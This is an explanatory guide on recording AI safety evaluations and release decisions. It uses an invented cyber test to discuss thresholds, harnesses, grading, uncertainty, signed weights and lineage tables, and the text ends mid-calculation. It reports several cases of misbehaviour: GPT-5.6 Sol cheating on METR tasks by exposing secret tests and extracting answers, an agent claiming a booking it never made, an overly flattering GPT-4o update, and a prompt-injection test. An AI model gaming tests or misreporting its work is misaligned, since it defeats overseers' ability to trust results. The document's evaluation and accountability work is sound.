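# Documenting and Reconstructing Safety Evaluations and Release Decisions for AI Models

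## What a safety evaluation and a release decision leave behind

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a planned test of whether the model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test new models for risks like hacking, biological weapons and deception before releasing them, and outside organisations often run some tests of their own. In the release decision that follows, someone chooses whether to make the model available, hold it back, or release it on conditions. The evaluation leaves behind files, often a great many, but the only record of the decision may be minutes and emails, or the memories of the people who were in the room.

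The public sees little of this material and relies mainly on the system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model's testing and safeguards, usually at release. Details of how the developer reached the results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Somebody may need those details later, to investigate an accident or to decide whether an old result still holds for a new version, and will have to rely on what the developer wrote down and kept.

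### How an evaluation runs

Cyber tests are a good example because their goal is clear. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a capture-the-flag challenge works. The evaluators give a model a fictional scenario and tell it that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine in the network. The model has to break in and retrieve it, by any method. Anthropic's first cyber evaluations, in February 2025, used Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges.

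Suppose a company has a cyber test of the same size. It gives its model five attempts, or runs, at each of the 40 tasks, for a total of 200 runs. The model passes 62 of them, or 31.0%. The company's threshold is 35%, or 70 passes, which is eight more than the model achieved. The company runs the test on checkpoint 7. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at one point in training. Training then continues, and customers receive checkpoint 9.

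Each run needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, enforces limits and collects the output. For one run of the cyber test, the harness starts a small simulated network and passes the scenario to the model. The model then issues commands one at a time, reading each result, until it submits a flag or hits a limit. The harness saves the prompts, the model's output, the tool calls and their results as a transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent in this way is testing the harness and the model together. The same weights may well score differently in another harness.

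A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the run passed. For a flag, a few lines of code can compare the submitted string with the hidden one. Code is cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it can fail a correct answer that arrives in an unexpected form. A language model can grade open-ended work, but its verdicts vary, and developers have to calibrate it against human graders, who are slow and expensive. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. A grader that reads only the transcript would pass that run, so the grader has to query the database to catch the error.

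Finally, the software counts the passes and someone writes up the result. Much of the record-keeping up to this point can be automatic. Inspect, an evaluation program from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log for every test, including tests that crash. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log contains the names of the test and the model, the settings, any errors and, for each sample, the input, output, target answer and score. If someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the old value stays in the log, and they can add a name and a reason. By default, though, Inspect saves the raw requests to the model and its raw replies only for the first few calls and for calls that failed.

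People have to write down why the company picked these 40 tasks and why it settled on 35%, because no software can log those reasons. The evaluation record is everything the company keeps about the test, including the plan, the transcripts and the scores.

### From the score to the decision

Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that models go through a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before developers decide whether to release them. A model can therefore have several scores on the same test, from different checkpoints, and a later reader has to find out which scores the decision-makers saw.

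OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. For each area of danger, it defines two levels of capability, High and Critical, and staff run evaluations designed to indicate whether a model may have reached them. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model at High can be released only once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, while a model at Critical also needs such safeguards during development. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising this framework, so anyone who judges an older decision needs the version that applied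 at the time.

Anthropic relies on what it calls Risk Reports. According to the company's list of changes to its policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request external review of these reports since April 2026. The Trust is a body of outside trustees that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

OpenAI wrote its thresholds in words. One way for a model to count as High in cybersecurity is to remove bottlenecks to cyber operations by automating them end to end against "reasonably hardened targets". The definition contains no percentage, so somebody has to argue that a given score amounts to High. The invented company did this in advance when it set the figure at 35%, and a later reader will want to know who chose that figure and why.

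The argument can also take weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the preceding few days. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had run additional evaluations and believed that Astra met the threshold. These are different findings based on different evidence, so a reviewer would need to know which tests supported each.

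Scores are only part of what decision-makers weigh. OpenAI described its safety evaluations as "one part of our decision making about model safety and deployment", in a statement quoted in CNBC's *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice'*. The decision record ties the parts together. It lists who decided on a release, the evidence they used, the configuration the decision covers and any conditions attached. The record includes the configuration because people use the deployed configuration, which is the checkpoint together with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), filters, tools and settings. There may be more than one decision to record, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

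### What a reader cannot learn from "31.0%"

The invented company's system card might give one line on the cyber test: 31.0%, below the threshold. The line is accurate for checkpoint 7, which the company tested, but a reader would naturally take it to describe the released model.

OpenAI drew criticism over a similar gap with its o1 model. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told CNBC that the company had run its preparedness evaluations on near-final versions, and that the later changes were too minor to require new tests. He conceded that OpenAI had missed an opportunity to explain the difference more clearly. His judgement may well be right, but an outsider cannot check it without a record of the changes. Filters can also create a gap between the tested and released systems. In the tests that Anthropic described in July 2026, the models had their usual safety training but ran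 without the classifiers and monitoring that the company adds for the public.

The number of attempts matters as much. The 62 passes may come from a model that solves twelve tasks every time, a thirteenth twice and the other 27 never, so that it solves 32.5% of the tasks at least once. They may equally come from a model that solves every task once or twice in five attempts, and therefore solves 100% of them at least once. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed pass^*k*. For an attacker who can easily try again, pass@5 is arguably more informative than the 31.0% pass rate, and nobody can derive it from that rate.

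The reader also can't tell what counted as a pass. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer. Tasks can also be faulty. When a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic suspects the task before the model. Suppose that five of the 40 cyber tasks were impossible and the model failed all 25 runs on them. Without those runs, the score is 62 out of 175, or 35.4%, which is over the threshold, so the release decision could depend on whether the company counted them.

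Chance alone could do the same. If the 200 runs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.31 × 0.69 / 200), about 3.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be about 24.6% to 37.4%. Attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, which usually makes the true interval wider.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned gaps of this kind into a checklist for published reports on chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts. They want developers to state the number of test items, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the grading method, the number of runs and the uncertainty. They also ask how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and whether anyone notably disagreed about them. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they recommend that the developer show it to an independent third party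 and publish that party's statement.

### Who asks, and for what

The developer's own staff are usually the first to need the record. An engineer comparing checkpoint 9 with checkpoint 7 needs to use the same tasks and harness for both, or the difference between the scores means little. After an accident, colleagues will ask which version was live and who approved it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that organisations often cannot answer such questions because the information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, or because nobody recorded it. They propose an audit trail, a time-ordered log of actions and decisions that a later reviewer can follow and check.

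Outside evaluators ask whether the developer's conclusion follows from its evidence. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Evaluators may not be free to publish what they learn in interviews. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Good documents make it much easier to establish a finding independently.

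A regulator wants to know whether the company did what the law and its own published rules required. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that explains how its safety practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so its internal records also matter legally. Courts tend to ask who knew what, and when. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. In the suit, Musk's lawyer contended that the company's chief executive had released a model without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported.

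Researchers want to rerun the test, or at least follow its reasoning. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. For example, a developer might claim that outside experts attacked a model and found that it gave no dangerous help with weapons above a threshold. A researcher checking that claim needs the experts' protocol, the threshold and its rationale, and the scope of the tests, but developers almost never publish the protocol or the rationale. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a set of questions about weapons can itself be dangerous. The paper proposes confidential review for such cases, which works only if the developer still has the material.

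### Complete, unsearched and missing records

The work needed to answer a question depends on the state of the record. Suppose an auditor asks the invented company whether checkpoint 7 scored 31.0%. If the record is complete, she can check the score by counting the 62 passes, rerunning the grader on the stored transcripts and comparing the checkpoint's identifier with the one in the decision record. She can also establish that nobody ran the test on checkpoint 9.

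Now suppose she asks whether the model reached the real internet in any of the 200 runs. The grader only compared flags, so the scores don't show this. The transcripts may well contain the answer, but nobody has read them with this question in mind. She needs a retrospective review, which is a search of stored records for something nobody looked for when the records were made. Anthropic carried out one in July 2026 on 141,006 runs. The record was complete for her question about the score, but to answer this one she has to decide what would count as evidence, search every transcript and estimate what her search might miss.

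Finally, suppose that the company has deleted the transcripts and the engineer who wrote the grader has left. The only surviving evidence is the 31.0% in the system card and an old slide that mentions 40 tasks. The auditor must now attempt a reconstruction, an account of the evaluation put together afterwards from whatever evidence remains. One attempt per task cannot give 31.0%, because twelve passes would give 30.0% and thirteen would give 32.5%. Two, three or four attempts per task cannot give it either, but five can, with 62 passes in 200 attempts. If the company gave every task the same number of attempts and excluded no runs, it therefore made at least five attempts at each. The auditor cannot tell from the figure which checkpoint the company tested, and she does not know whether it tested checkpoint 9 and lost the results or never tested it.

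## What to write down about an evaluation

If someone had made a short record at the time, the auditor would not have had to guess. Some fields in such a record only save later readers trouble, but several published results show that others can change what the evaluation appears to have found.

### The question, the threshold and the tasks

The record begins with the question the test should answer. "How good is the model at hacking?" is too loose, since any score could count as an answer. The invented company might ask whether its model, working alone with ordinary tools, can break into small simulated networks. Nine countries and the European Union recommend defining what a test measures, and what it leaves out, before running it. Their recommendation appears in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation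 of Large Language Models* (2026).

The plan should record when the threshold was set as well as its value, because a company that picks 35% after seeing a score of 31.0% hasn't tested anything. The plan must also state how to compare the score with the threshold. If the company compares the score itself, the model stays below 35% with 69 passes or fewer. If the company wants the whole 95% interval below 35%, the limit drops to 57 passes, even assuming all 200 runs are independent. With 62 passes, the model meets the first rule but not the second.

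The record needs the task set's name and version, an identifier for each task, and every exclusion with its reason and date. Excluding a few faulty tasks could put the invented company over its threshold, so a reader will want to know whether someone excluded them before or after seeing the results. The version matters because authors sometimes correct their benchmarks.

The format of the questions also belongs in the record. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct choice. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports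 say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). The easier format may have hidden real progress in a dangerous field. OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not fully explain the different results.

### What the model had to work with

The next fields cover the prompts, the tools, the budget and the number of attempts. The company should keep the full text of the prompts, because nobody can repeat the test from a summary such as "standard instructions". Evaluators often revise a prompt several times, for instance to stop the model from refusing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to document what they changed each time, why, and how the results changed. Without these notes, a reader can't tell whether 31.0% came from the first prompt or the best of twenty.

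A budget needs a definition of what counts toward it. A limit of two million tokens could cover everything the model reads and writes, or only what it writes. A limit of four hours could include or exclude the time the model spends waiting for a busy server. Either ambiguity could easily double the resources a later evaluator gives the model.

The record must also include the harness, which can greatly change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for OpenAI's model on the same set of games. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

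OpenAI had already shown in July how much these features matter. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's version had a limit of 175,000 tokens instead of characters. The company considers the two limits close for this benchmark, but they would differ greatly for ordinary English text.

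Astra's two headline scores also came from different reasoning effort settings, maximum for the 62.7% and high for the 99.9%. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. Effort matters much more within the Standard harness, where Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. It scored 35.2% with no reasoning, higher than at low effort, so readers can't infer a missing setting from the score.

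Many news reports soon compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without saying that the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage did the same. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's lead is about 55 points, rather than the 92 points in the mixed comparison.

ARC Prize and OpenAI prefer different test conditions. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for every company's models, so that their scores are comparable. OpenAI recommends the settings that its customers use, which also give its models higher scores. A safety evaluation of how much damage an attacker could do arguably needs the stronger harness, because an attacker would choose it too. When the purpose is to compare checkpoint 9 with checkpoint 7, the harness must stay the same. ARC Prize now publishes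 both results with labels, and a company could do the same in its records.

### The environment as it was

Evaluators normally plan to cut a cyber test's simulated network off from the internet. A configuration file can show this plan, but a firewall rule may be missing or a software server may still be reachable. In some Anthropic tests, a misconfiguration gave models real internet access. The record therefore needs two entries for the environment, one for the specification and one for what somebody observed.

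The harness can make this observation automatically by trying to contact an outside address from inside the simulated network at the start of each run and saving the result. That check won't catch a connection that opens later, so the evaluators should also log all outgoing traffic at the network's boundary. They should note any simulated machine that failed to start, because the model can't break into it and the run will look like an ordinary failure.

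If nobody checked, the entry should read "not checked", because a blank could also mean that the evaluators looked and found nothing. This also applies to the model's conduct. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code in a third harness, it reported no evidence that the model had tried to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment around it. The strength of this finding depends on what ARC Prize monitored and how closely, so the record of such a test should include both.

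### What counted as a pass

When a program grades answers by comparing flags, the record should contain the program's version and how it treats small differences, such as a missing bracket. If the grader is a language model, the company should keep the model's exact version, its instructions, and the results of a comparison with human graders. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends making that comparison on a representative sample of answers.

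The company must also decide what to do when a model gets the right answer in a forbidden way. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it used software tasks to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that determined its score. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

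METR normally counts such runs as failures, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. When it discarded them, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

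The interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates. It accounts only for chance variation under one scoring rule, not for the choice of rule. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would think the estimate much more certain than METR does.

The same choice could decide the invented company's result. Suppose that in ten of the 138 failed runs, the model got the flag from a file the harness had left exposed. The score is 31.0% if the company counts these runs as failures and 32.6% (62 out of 190) if it discards them. If it counts them as passes, the score is 36.0% (72 out of 200), which is over the threshold.

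METR's normal rule suits a measure of useful work, because a program that only fools its tests is useless. In a test of hacking, the same rule could hide the ability the company is looking for. The safest practice is to record what happened separately from the verdict and mark every run in which the model cheated, so that a later reader can apply either rule. The company should also keep the exact wording of each task, since METR believes that prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

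### Every run, and the people involved

The record needs a line for each of the 200 runs, with the task, the attempt number, the outcome, the reason the run ended and the location of the transcript. The reason matters because a model that runs out of tokens might have passed with a larger budget, while one that submits a wrong flag has finished its attempt and failed. If most of the failed runs hit the token limit, the 31.0% may reflect the budget more than the model's ability.

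Crashed runs need the same treatment. Suppose three of the 138 failures were crashes. Leaving them out would give 62 passes out of 197, or 31.5%. Running them again could give up to 65 out of 200, or 32.5%. Neither change matters much here, but a rerun gives the model another attempt, and someone who can discard runs without a record can raise or lower a score. The company should keep the original log of every run it repeats or excludes, with the reason.

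The record should name the people who wrote the plan, ran the test, checked the grading and accepted the result, and give the date of each step. An investigator will then know whom to ask, and can see whether the threshold was set before the score was known and whether the same person set the threshold and judged the result.

If outsiders ran the test, the record should also include their terms of access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But it told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

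Here is the record for the invented company's test, with the source of each entry.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model, working alone with ordinary tools, break into small simulated networks? | Person, before the runs |
| Threshold | 35% of runs (70 of 200), compared with the score itself. Reason: in an earlier trial, models above this level completed the first stage of an intrusion without help | Person, before the runs |
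| Model | Checkpoint 7, with its identifier | Software |
| Tasks | Version 3 of the task set; 40 tasks, listed by identifier; no exclusions | Software; a person explains any exclusion |
| Prompts and tools | Full text of the fourth draft, with the three earlier drafts and their trial results; command line and Python | Software; a person explains each change |
| Budget and attempts | Two million tokens, read and written, and four hours of clock time per run; five attempts per task | Software |
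| Environment | Specified: no internet access. Observed: not checked | Software for the specification; nobody for the observation |
| Grading | Exact match with the flag, grader version 1.2; a flag obtained by a forbidden route counts as a failure and gets a mark | Software for the version; person for the rule |
| Outcomes | 62 passes and 138 failures, including three crashes; one line and one transcript per run | Software |
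| People and dates | Plan signed 2 March; runs 9 to 11 March; result accepted 13 March; a name for each step | Software for the run times; person for the rest |

The weak point is that the company never checked whether the simulated network was really closed, but the record at least makes this clear.

### How uncertain the 31.0% is

With the outcome of every run on file, a reader can work out how much the score might owe to chance. The answer depends on how far the five attempts at a task resemble each other. For *n* runs with *m* attempts per task and a pass rate *p*, the standard error is approximately

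√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) )

where *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the standard error is the 3.3 percentage points calculated earlier, with a 95% interval of 24.6% to 37.4%. If the five attempts always agree, *ρ* is 1. The company has then learned no more from 200 runs than it would have from 40, and the standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69 / 40), or about 7.3 points. The interval becomes 16.7% to 45.3%.

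Both intervals contain 35%. The score is below the threshold, but it doesn't show that the model's underlying pass rate is.

If the five attempts at each task always agreed, the total number of passes would be a multiple of five. The invented test had 62 passes, so its standard error can't quite reach the upper extreme, but it can come very close. The uneven model described earlier, which solves twelve tasks every time and never solves most of the others, also has a standard error of about 7.3 points. The company can find its own standard error by calculating the pass rate for each of the 40 tasks and measuring how widely the rates vary.

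The calculation also shows what further testing would help. The company would need about 514 independent runs for a score of 31.0% to have an interval that ends below 35%. If repeated attempts at a task always give the same result, it would need about 514 different tasks, and extra attempts at the existing 40 would add nothing.

Which interval is right depends on the question at the top of the record. The wider one is right if the 40 tasks are a sample of the networks that an attacker might face. If the company only wants to know how the model does on these 40 tasks, a model whose attempts at each task always have the same result would get the same score every time. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, recommends a type of statistical model that can separate differences between tasks from chance variation within them. NIST applied it to 22 advanced language models on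 three benchmarks and found that it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Log formats and reporting standards

Evaluators can reuse fields from the log format of Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation program, which covers most of what software can capture. UK AISI's reference page for the format, *inspect_ai.log*, lists fields for the task version, sample identifiers, number of attempts, software package versions, and limits on tokens, time and cost. It also lists a field for the commit, which identifies a saved version of the code. A separate flag shows whether the code had uncommitted changes. If it did, the commit does not fully identify what ran.

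The format can also record changes made during and after a test. If someone raises a limit halfway through, the log can include the old and new values, who made the change and why. If someone invalidates a run, the run stays in the log with that person's name and, ideally, a reason. According to UK AISI, when evaluators repeat a failed test with Inspect's retry function, the program writes a new log and keeps the old one.

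Inspect has no dedicated field for a threshold or a fingerprint of the model's weights, although users can add both as free-form metadata. It stores the sandbox's type and its configuration file, which specifies the environment. The company would have to add its own check of the network.

STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological tests, covers much of what Inspect leaves out. Its 28 criteria include the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, an example question with an answer, and a comparison with human performance. A developer should also state what evidence would have changed its conclusions and whether it registered those conditions in advance.

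STREAM is a standard for published reports, and a report can satisfy it without the material an investigator would need. Its checklist has no items for the test environment's network access, crashed runs or the people who did the work. STREAM also applies only to benchmarks about chemical and biological weapons, although McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to fields such as cybersecurity would be fairly simple. It measures only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test could score highly if it is well described.

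NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance in January 2026, with sections on setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, on running the evaluation, and on analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST described them as preliminary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew attention to research on the reliability of AI agents, and reliability is another reason to keep every run.

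The international guide of July 2026 builds on NIST's draft and gives more detail on getting a model's best performance. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it omits most of what the company would write about its threshold. It also excludes tests of agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. The invented cyber test involves an agent, so neither this guide nor STREAM formally covers it. An evaluator could still combine Inspect's log with STREAM's questions about interpretation, but would need to add the observed environment, the reasons for exclusions and the names.

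### What published system cards leave out

Companies publish only a little of this. Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess three reports from the spring of 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partially or not at all. All three then settled disagreements together and invited the companies to object.

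They recorded the best result any report achieved on each of 23 criteria. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partially, and the remaining seven were not met by any. No report gave an example test question, full details of how the company drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions.

The reports documented individual tests less fully than this composite suggests. The o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

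The omissions could mislead a reader about how dangerous the model is. The Gemini report compared the model's scores only with earlier Gemini models' scores. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison favors the model.

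The study is small and covers reports that came out before STREAM, so it can't show how much developers have disclosed since then. The researchers helped write the standard, and they accept that others could reasonably disagree with some of their judgements. They chose companies whose reports were among the most detailed available, which suggests that many other reports of the time contained less.

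*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is a broader assessment that reaches a similar conclusion, though it relies on expert judgement rather than a count. It says that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation and usually doesn't show whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. When a system card omits a detail, an outside reader can't tell whether the company failed to record it or withheld it for security or commercial reasons.

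### How much time a full record takes

Evaluators often work quickly before a release, and they could object that documentation leaves less time for testing. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that many teams run and review these tests under intense time pressure. They argue that this makes a common standard more useful, because pressure increases the risk of mistakes and a standard removes the need to debate what to include.

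Most of the record takes little staff time, because software can save the versions, prompts, settings, limits, outcomes, errors and times while the test runs. Ojewale and colleagues built a small program to add an audit trail to existing work on language models. They describe the extra burden as modest, although they were assessing their own tool.

Storage is a more serious cost, since a single log can run to several gigabytes. UK AISI reports that recent changes to Inspect have made the logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller, with greater savings for longer tasks. Companies that still find the logs too large can leave out some raw data, provided they note the omission.

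A person has to write down the question, the threshold and its rationale, the rule for forbidden routes, the reasons for any exclusions or changes to the prompt, and the names of those responsible. For the invented test, that might take a page or two. The team has to make most of these decisions anyway, so the extra work is mostly writing them down. Comparing an automated grader with human graders takes longer, but it is part of testing the model properly, and a company that skips it has a less reliable score and a less complete record.

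When the record is written matters more than how long it is. An engineer can export the settings from a log months later, but she can't recover an honest reason for the 35% figure once everyone knows the model scored 31.0%.

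## Showing which model was tested and which was released

The invented company's record lists checkpoint 7 as the tested model, but customers use checkpoint 9 under a product name that doesn't mention a checkpoint. Before anyone applies the 31.0% figure to the product, someone has to trace what changed between the two checkpoints and judge whether the changes matter.

### Why a product name is not enough

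OpenAI released its o1 model on 5 December 2024 and an improved o1 twelve days later. In the online system card, OpenAI (2024) warns that the results don't cover the improved version or any later one. In the April system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) compares those models with o1 and notes that the figures for o1 come from its latest version, so they might differ slightly from those at launch.

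Some scores differed by more than that. On PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people, o1's accuracy was 55% in the first card and 47% in the second. Its score rose from 70% to 89% on a test of whether a message from an outside developer could trick it into saying a phrase that its system prompt had forbidden. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, another factual test, was 47% both times. The differences could come from the model, the test or the grading, and a reader can't tell which from the name "o1".

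A company can also reverse a change. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had rolled back a GPT-4o update after finding that it made the model too flattering. The product was called GPT-4o throughout.

The same weights can behave in different ways. A system prompt can make the model refuse certain requests, a filter can block its answers, and a web search tool can give it information it never learned. Many providers also quantize their models, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory and money. This rounding changes the model's output, sometimes noticeably.

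Ojewale and colleagues recommend versioning prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies, so that every change has a recorded author and time. In their example, a bank investigates bad mortgage advice from its chatbot. The investigators need to know which model, prompt templates and generation settings were live at the time. They also need to know the feature flags, the switches that turn a version on for only some users. Two customers could get different configurations on the same afternoon, so the bank has to record who received each configuration and when.

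### Hashes and signatures

The company can identify the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length computed from the file that contains them. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hash in the evaluation record matches the hash of the file on the company's servers, the two files are the same.

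A mismatch between two hashes is less informative. Converting a model's file to another format changes the hash but not necessarily the model's behaviour. Training the model on hacking tasks for a week also changes the hash, and nobody can tell from the two hashes which of these happened. The hashes can also match when the running model has changed, because some software quantizes the weights as it loads them without changing the stored file. The company therefore needs a version number for every other part of the deployed configuration, including the system prompt, filters, tools, numerical precision, generation settings and the software that runs the model.

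A hash recorded beside a file doesn't protect against someone who replaces both, but a digital signature can. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a tool for signing models in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as supporting models of any format and size.

The tool hashes each of the model's files, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key that only the developer should hold. To check the model, a recipient verifies the signature with the matching public key, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. One signature covers the entire manifest, so the check will fail if anyone has altered a listed file (Maruseac, Wickens and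 colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. Developers should sign the model again after fine-tuning, quantizing or otherwise changing it, and users should ideally verify the signature just before loading it. The invented company could sign checkpoint 7 when it saves it and have the harness verify the signature before the first of the 200 runs. Its production servers could verify checkpoint 9's signature before loading it.

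A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, but not that the model performs well or is safe. Customers whose software sends requests to the model through an API can't check the signature because they never receive the files.

The Coalition would also let developers sign claims about a model, such as its benchmark score. The company could sign a statement that the model with checkpoint 7's hash passed 62 of 200 runs. A reader could then be confident about who made the claim and that nobody had edited it, but the claim could still be false. The Coalition responds that people who catch a signer making a false claim can stop trusting that signer.

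### The lineage table

The hashes show that checkpoints 7 and 9 are different. A lineage table lists each step between them and every other difference between the tested and released configurations, with a judgement on whether each one requires new tests. Here is the invented company's table, with shortened hashes.

| Change | Tested | Released | Does it call for a new test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from checkpoint 7 to 8: programming tasks | Checkpoint 7, hash 3f9a… | Replaced by checkpoint 8, hash 81c2… | Yes. Better programming could mean better hacking |
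| Training from checkpoint 8 to 9: tone and format | Not included | Checkpoint 9, hash c41e… | Not alone, but a test of checkpoint 9 will cover it |
| Precision | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits per weight | Not alone. Test checkpoint 9 at 8 bits |
| System prompt | Test prompt, fourth draft | Product prompt, version 12 | No. The test prompt was written to bring out hacking ability |
| Filters | None | Cyber filter, version 2.1 | Not for ability, since the filter can only block output. The filter needs its own test |
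| Tools | Command line and Python | Command line, Python and web search | Yes. The model could look up known weaknesses |

The person who makes each judgement should sign and date it, and describe the change in enough detail for someone else to disagree with the judgement. "Minor improvements" would not be enough for the first row. Someone should also judge the changes together, because a model that programs a little better may gain much more from web search than the old one would have. The table needs a new row whenever the product changes. Providers that sign the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) already commit to updating a model's documentation when they update the model.

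### Why a quick retest may settle nothing

According to the table, the company should test checkpoint 9. Suppose it is short of time and gives the checkpoint one attempt at each of the 40 tasks. Checkpoint 9 passes 15 (37.5%), which is 6.5 percentage points above checkpoint 7's score and also above the 35% threshold.

If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 200 + 0.375 × 0.625 / 40) ≈ 0.083

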